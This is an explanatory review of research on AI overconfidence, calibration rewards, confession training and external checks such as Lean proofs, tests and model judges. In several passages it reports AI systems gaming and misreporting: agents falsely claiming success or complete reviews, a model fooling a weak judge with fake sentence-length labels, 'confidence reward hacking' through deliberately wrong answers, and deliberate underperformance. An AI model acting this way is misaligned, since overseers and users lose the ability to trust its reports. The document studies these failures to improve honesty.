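*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) asked 38 models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that didn't change the correct answer. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated those versions as easier. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason. The passages were distractions rather than familiar patterns, so the experiment supports only the narrower point that a change can make a problem look easier to a model while making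 the model more likely to fail.

More capable models can also explain away evidence that doesn't fit their answer. *MedEinst* (2026) is a benchmark of medical cases altered so that the familiar diagnosis is wrong. Some models overlooked the decisive evidence, while GPT-5 sometimes identified it but invented a mechanism to make it fit the familiar diagnosis. A coding agent could likewise explain away evidence that its patch will fail, and the extra detail would make its explanation more persuasive.

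Some evidence suggests that coding agents have a similar habit. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had GPT-5 attempt 50 tasks five times each. It submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of the patches passed the tests. All five patches failed on 19 of the tasks, and the failed patches tended to repeat the same mistaken fix. The agent had apparently misread the problem in the same way each time, so comparing its attempts would have wrongly suggested that they were right. This doesn't show that the misreading came from a familiar pattern. To test that directly, researchers could change a well-known bug slightly so that the standard fix fails, much as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles, and then ask the agent how likely its patch is to work.

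### Explanations with less evidence

Ivanov and colleagues propose that agents get plenty of feedback on whether code runs and very little on whether it serves its purpose. Odoo returns an error if the agent misspells the name of a database field, but not if it buys from the wrong country's suppliers. An agent that learns to treat the absence of errors as success will report success whether or not it did the right thing.

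Missing feedback about purpose could explain both the plugin that started in isolation and the supplier names, but Ivanov and colleagues didn't test this. They could have made Odoo return a warning whenever an order broke a rule, then checked whether false reports became rarer. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that agents predicted their own scores better when given more information, while extra reasoning had almost no effect on their overconfidence. This doesn't show that missing feedback about purpose causes the false reports.

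The same problem is clearer in data analysis, because code that analyses meaningless data still runs and prints a result. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent how often a repeat of an analysis would give a more positive conclusion. The agent's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with what happened in repeats when the data contained a real pattern, but only 0.18 when it didn't.

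Agents also rarely learn how their work turned out. The conversation ends when the user accepts the patch, so the model never learns about a bug that appears a month later. The contract experiment tests part of this explanation, since it gave the models the result of every attempt. Some models, mainly the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, then made much better decisions, but others hardly changed. Most became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, and a few small ones became worse. Missing feedback therefore seems to explain some of the excess optimism but little of the poor ranking. However, nine results in a conversation are weak evidence of what a model could learn from thousands of outcomes in training. For such training, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the outcome label should be whether the whole task eventually succeeds, because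 many different steps can be reasonable.

Training may also have rewarded the appearance of success. If the people or programs that grade an agent can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, an honest "I read only half of the files" may score lower than a false claim to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible cause but did not test it. They note that OpenAI explained false claims by its earlier model o3 in a similar way, and later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

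A bias towards their own work seems a weaker explanation for the models' overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches for 25 tasks, and both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches had also succeeded more often in the main experiment. Both models were overconfident about each other's patches too.

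The other explanation, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests, is that an agent defends a choice it has already made. This could add to overconfidence when an agent reports on its own work. It can't be the main cause in the experiment with 100 patches, because the estimates were already far too high before any code had been written.

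## Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers choose what a model is rewarded for, so they could directly reward it for stating its confidence honestly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model states.

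In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way. Its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got most of the problems wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a smaller Qwen3 model more accurate but hardly changed its AUROC, which went from 0.806 to 0.809. ECE fell slightly, because a model that always sounds sure looks better calibrated when it is right more often.

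Models lose some of their calibration earlier, during instruction tuning and preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that before those stages, even some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered immediately.

### One reward for the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

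R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

The two terms might seem to conflict, since a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. For an answer with probability p of being right, the first term averages p, and the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The difference is

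p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is the true probability that it is correct (q = p), which gives an average score of p². Because p² grows with p, the best policy is to give the likeliest answer along with its true probability. Suppose the chatbot gives 1.5 bar a 60% chance of being the right pressure and 1 bar a 30% chance. Answering 1.5 bar with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while answering 1 bar with 30% confidence scores 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

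### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

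| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model that scores the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

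The model with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. It improved discrimination less. A model that stated 62.1% for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 came from lowering confidence overall.

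On the other datasets, RLCR left less than half the calibration error of ordinary training, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large. Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence scores for different answers to the same question totaled no more than 100%, as they should when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals exceeded 100%.

The reward affected calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE to 0.09 and cut its average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

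In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. The second model ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched it only after a short round of fine-tuning on example analyses, and the fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Small changes to the reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. With the original squared penalty, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2² = 0.04 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. If a developer doubles the penalty to stress calibration, the honest answer's average falls to 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.12, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0.

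Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Under the doubled penalty, it increases the model's expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

They also prove a general result for any scoring rule under which the model gets the highest reward for a given answer by stating its honest confidence. Under such a rule, the model has no reason to answer wrongly as long as, at the lowest possible confidence, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. Checking the lowest confidence is enough because the reward for a right answer rises with stated confidence and the reward for a wrong one falls. RLCR just meets the condition, since right and wrong answers both get 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty breaks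 it, because a right answer at zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0.

The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. Even with 1 added for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than an honest attempt whose chance of being right is below about 65%.

The rule from Kalai and colleagues penalizes an error by t/(1 − t) at threshold t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this rule over many thresholds always gives a reward that meets their condition. RLCR's reward is one such average, with weight 2(1 − t) on each threshold. Stating 60% is like answering at every threshold below 60% and abstaining at all the others.

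The hacking also happens in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. The doubled penalty led to lower accuracy than a reward for correctness alone, with 53% versus 63% on easy questions, 23% versus 42% on medium ones and 10% versus 21% on hard ones. In the final batch of training, the model answered one question eight times with the same company name, nearly always at 70% confidence. It answered another with "Unknown" or something similar all eight times, at 0% confidence.

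Accuracy fell almost to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely changed on an easier set or on the unmodified HotpotQA, so a flawed reward doesn't always lead to hacking. That makes the flaw easy to miss, especially if overall accuracy is rising.

The doubled penalty works much like an instruction to abstain below 50%. Many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right, but the developer never chose that threshold. The reward is also the same for "Unknown" as for an invented valve at 0% confidence, and the model gets no further practice on the questions it answers with "Unknown".

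Even with the original penalty, a model gains little by attempting hard questions, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of only 0.01. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions. Training for correctness alone cut this to 6%, while training with RLCR's reward left it at 25%. Accuracy on those questions was 21.3% after training for correctness alone and 18.9% with RLCR. A developer who looks only at accuracy would call this a failure of the method, though I would not.

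### What calibration costs in accuracy

The proof describes the best possible policy, and training only moves a model towards it. Studies from 2026 disagree about how this training affects accuracy. Ma and colleagues found a large loss on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found losses that varied by model. Wang and colleagues, who had shown that reasoning models rarely state low confidence, found a small gain.

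| Study, model and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
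| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, six mathematics tests | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The large drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only about two problems, because the test has just 30. Over all five tests the loss was under one point. The Llama model's seven-point loss is harder to dismiss because it is an average over six tests.

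Ma and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model's more confident attempts are more often correct, rewarding correct attempts also raises its average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average, so the two goals push the same parameters in opposite directions. The researchers therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence score tokens. With this split, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.6% and ECE was 0.19. Lee and Lee instead have the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer, which brought the Llama model back up to 56.7%.

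Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight on the Brier penalty and found that improving calibration this way reduced accuracy, and vice versa. They also trained a model with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on graduate-level science questions. It answered 37.6% of them correctly with an ECE of 0.56, which means that its stated confidence averaged about 94%. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though *CALIBER* (2026) includes one with 30 billion.

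### Calibrated scores that cannot sort answers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors to 5% of those accepted. On mathematics, a user could accept only 0.8% of the answers from the model trained with RLCR, although 73.1% of its answers were right.

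Even when ECE is low, a model can give many answers the same score, and a threshold can't separate the safer ones from the rest. If a model states 95% for a third of its answers and 8% of those are wrong, the calibration error in that group is only three points, but any threshold accepts or rejects the whole group.

Part of the cause is that a model learns only from the confidence scores it tries. If it states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100, the one attempt at 40% has almost no influence on training. In one RLCR run by Wang and colleagues, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. They therefore fine-tuned the model before RLCR to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers per question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, for example, the right answers get a target of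 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They trained the model on the reasoning from right answers only. On mathematics, this raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, lowered its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09, and slightly improved accuracy.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, changes the reward. It pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit. The reward is larger the further a right answer is above the threshold or a wrong answer is below it. Additional rewards encourage the model to spread out its confidence scores. The share of mathematics answers a user could accept at 5% error rose to 42.4%, with the same accuracy as RLCR.

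Spreading out the scores is probably essential, because with a fixed threshold and only the main reward, the model would do best by giving 100% to any answer more likely right than wrong. When the scores have to spread out, the model earns the most reward by giving the highest scores to the answers most likely to be right. But CARE's scores are then no longer meant as probabilities, so a developer who wants "70%" to mean a 70% chance of being right would have to rescale them using known outcomes.

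### Rewarding a confession

For some failures, such as an agent skipping half the files it was meant to review, an admission is more useful than a probability. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for such admissions. After answering, the model receives a system message with instructions to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the report only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce that reward.

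OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction, so the share of violations it failed to admit may be higher.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the result. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

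Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the chances of success to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. If an honest solution to a coding task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, the trick gets more reward on average. A confession that hides the trick might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one should succeed more often, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated and the judge can easily check this.

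The argument is weaker when the model doesn't know what it did wrong. To verify a claim that everything went well, the judge has to check the whole answer, which is the hard task confessions were meant to avoid. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A chatbot that sincerely names the wrong valve doesn't know it has an error to confess, though it might list the valve as an uncertainty.

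OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with only small-scale training, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Barak and colleagues add that a fixed report may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. In their follow-up, training made admissions more common on most tests but apparently less common on one where the model had deliberately underperformed. On that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

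### Where the labels come from

Every reward for calibrated confidence described here needs an outcome label for each answer. Such labels are plentiful in mathematics and coding but scarce for open-ended advice. Even if someone tries a model's procedure for a rare boiler and reports that it didn't work, the report doesn't show which step was wrong.

Some methods don't need such labels. A judge can score a confession without them, but it rewards an honest account of what the model did, which can be accurate even when the model's advice is wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions a method that corrects the finished chatbot using the better calibration of a model that has completed only the first stage of training. This can restore calibration lost in later training, but it can't supply facts about boilers that neither model has learned.

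A developer could also replace outcome labels with something easier to collect, such as users' ratings. The proof behind RLCR would still hold, but the model would learn to state the probability that a user will like the answer. Users usually rate a repair procedure before they have tried it, so a high rating doesn't show that the procedure works.

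## Checks outside the model: tests, proofs and sources

Outcome labels come from checks outside the model, such as a proof checker, software tests, a document or, less reliably, a second model. These checks differ greatly in how much they establish, and the strongest are in mathematics.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if its proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel rejects a wrong step even if it would read well in English, however long the proof is. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms and gives a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. If the author skipped a step with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for unfinished work, the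 list shows that too.

The manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, because such a proof could exploit a bug or quietly change what the notation means. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels.

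A person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated statement that someone names "TheRiemannHypothesis" although it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, have checked its statements of several famous conjectures. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

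In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, and one such sphere is enough to refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the theorem proved in Lean is the negation of the conjecture, and its proof uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps.

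The papers also state that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. The lead paper reaches its result by a different route, which builds on earlier work by Kim Morrison. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that this route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" When a result is described as "verified in Lean", it is therefore worth asking which statement Lean checked.

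### A counterexample anyone can evaluate

Some mathematical answers are easy to check without a proof language. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a short social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, and if this is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that such a map can also be undone as a whole. The counterexample turns x, y and z into

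F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. At the second point, xy = −3/2, which makes F₁ equal to −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two components equal 0. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but software can expand it at once.

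The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant could be non-zero, and all of them must be zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof language, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

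In one case, arithmetic was a better guide than a model's opinion. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after someone found a counterexample, what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found one, probably because its training text ended too early to include the news. The counterexample is a map defined by three polynomials, and anyone who evaluates them at two points can see that the map has no inverse.

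### Proving that code is correct

A program can also be proved correct, if somebody first writes down exactly what it must do. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote such specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounds to contain every point and to touch the outermost ones. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every possible set of points, not only those somebody chose for a test.

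Claude Opus 4.8 passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks without help and on about 95% when Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification. When it wrote its own specification and checked its code against it, it passed 84% to 86%, about the same as without help. In a separate audit, other AI agents judged only 56% of its specifications acceptable. Most of the rejected ones covered only part of what the bug report required. A proof that code meets an incomplete specification doesn't show that the code does everything the bug report requires, just as proving a theorem named "TheRiemannHypothesis" doesn't prove the hypothesis if the theorem states it wrongly.

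Even the proofs with correct specifications apply only to a model of the changed code, written in a language the proof checker can read. The evidence that this model matches the real program comes from random testing and AI auditors, not from a proof.

### What passing the tests shows

Most software has tests but no formal specification. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so it shows only how the program behaves on that input. Tests can also accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one.

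Ma and colleagues looked for wrong patches among those that had passed by having an AI auditor write new tests that the original human fix passed and Claude's patch failed. The new tests failed 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 32%, and lowered the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper's figure of 26.8% is the share of all 500 tasks. The true share of wrong patches may be lower, because the auditor judged patches against the original fix, and some may differ from it harmlessly.

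*SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the tests for these tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the original fix, so the researchers had to revise or remove them. The revised tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (20%).

Correct patches often fail the original tests, although *SWE-ABS* describes these tests as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that every correct patch passes them. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that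 wasn't in the bug report, so a patch that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

Such tests can reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

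OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

The experiment in which agents judged a hundred patches drew its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so some of its outcome labels are probably wrong. Even if every broken task had rejected a correct patch, the agents would still have been overconfident. Their true success rates would be at most 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, while their average estimates after the work were 73%, 77% and 61%. The evidence that the estimates ranked patches poorly is weaker, because random errors in the labels pull AUROC towards 0.5 even when the estimates are informative.

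Tests are more reliable when the task specifies exactly which outputs are right. *LiveCodeBench* takes its problems from programming contests, whose organisers design tests to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that passed such tests but differed from the reference solution, and found only four wrong. It also cites a rate of 6.5% from another sample of 101.

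### Claims with a source attached

Most factual claims have to be checked against a document. A chatbot with web search can attach a link to each claim, and the user can read the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how often such links support the claims in research reports from 14 models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
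|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only glances at the linked page will nearly always find it relevant, but for most of these models about half of the claims lack support. All six models have successors, which may do better. The figures may also be too harsh, because a language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the software applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

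More searching made the reports less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The errors may arise when a model combines many pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that most agents in multi-agent research systems made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document.

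Having a source does not determine whether a claim is true. In a forum post, an installer might wrongly advise opening the left-hand valve, or give advice that is correct for a different boiler from the same maker. Still, a link to the manual makes the user's task much easier, because someone with no knowledge of heating can check in a minute that page 12 names the valve and that the cover shows the right boiler.

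### Grading by a second model

When nobody has time to read every page or patch, developers often have a second model grade them. That model's error rate has to be measured on cases where the right verdict is already known. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol detect tests that reject correct patches. They used 206 benchmark tasks that earlier human reviews and agents' results had shown to be faulty or fine. When a task was flagged only if both models agreed, they caught 89% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fine ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18%.

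We can use error rates like these to convert a verdict into a confidence score. Suppose one task in five is faulty. The pair would correctly flag 0.89 × 0.2 = 17.8% of all tasks and wrongly flag 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%, so a flagged task would be faulty with probability 17.8/21.0, or 85%. With GPT alone, the probability would be 57%. The false-alarm rates were measured on tasks that at least 90% of the leading agents solved, so the judges may raise more false alarms on harder tasks.

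Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of the 2,186 failed patches they regraded then passed. Some of these may still be wrong, since 29% of the failed patches also passed when Claude had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair, so GPT's vote added nothing to Claude's on those 206 tasks. Extra judges usually add less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

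k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges like these could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

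*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice questions about law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

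*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that are from the same developer or are more accurate. A developer who picks the strongest model as a grader therefore gets fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to match those of the model being graded. A second model is more useful if it has to produce something a person can check, as the bug-finding reviewer did when it named the function that dropped a field.

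### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it. To factorise 8,051, someone must try one divisor after another, but a single multiplication confirms that it is 83 × 97. A short calculation can also confirm the Jacobian counterexample, no matter who found it or how.

Some counterexamples are harder to check. To confirm that a sphere is exotic, a mathematician has to rule out every possible smooth match with the ordinary sphere, and no calculation at two points can do that. A computer can check the Lean proof mechanically, but somebody had to produce the proof first. Checking also requires a definition of a right answer. In *SWE-Proof*, Claude could write code and prove things about it, but often failed to state everything the code was meant to do.

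The only way to check a chatbot's instructions for a one-off repair may be to follow them, which may flood the kitchen if the chatbot has named the wrong valve. Each failure would supply one of the labelled errors the detection theorem requires, but the label could be wrong, since the pressure may have dropped because of a leak unrelated to the procedure.

Medical advice is harder still to check. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug for back pain and the pain is gone three weeks later. Back pain often fades without treatment, and the patient can't relive those weeks without the drug to see whether it helped. A clinical trial can show how often the drug helps by comparing groups, but not whether it helped this patient. A doctor can quickly check the advice against a guideline, which catches many errors, but a match shows only that the advice is standard.

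Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but by then it is too late to act on it. Asking several models in the meantime adds little, because they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, an older Claude model and an older Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both state 60% will both be too high if the event doesn't happen. By the formula for panels of judges, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

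## What deployed chatbots do with uncertainty

Most people who ask a chatbot about a boiler can't check the answer with a proof checker or a second engineer. They depend on the chatbot to respond "I don't know" when it can't answer correctly, and current models differ widely in how often they do so.

### How often current models guess

The most recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 questions once, in its own words and without web search or other tools.

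The company reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

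This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. It leaves out right answers, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%. A model with 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 abstentions has a higher rate, 12/20 or 60%, although it makes fewer errors.

The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, out of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Similar arithmetic gives approximate rates for the other models, but only a range for Astra, whose accuracy is known only to be between those of Opus 5.5 and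 Fable 5.2.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |
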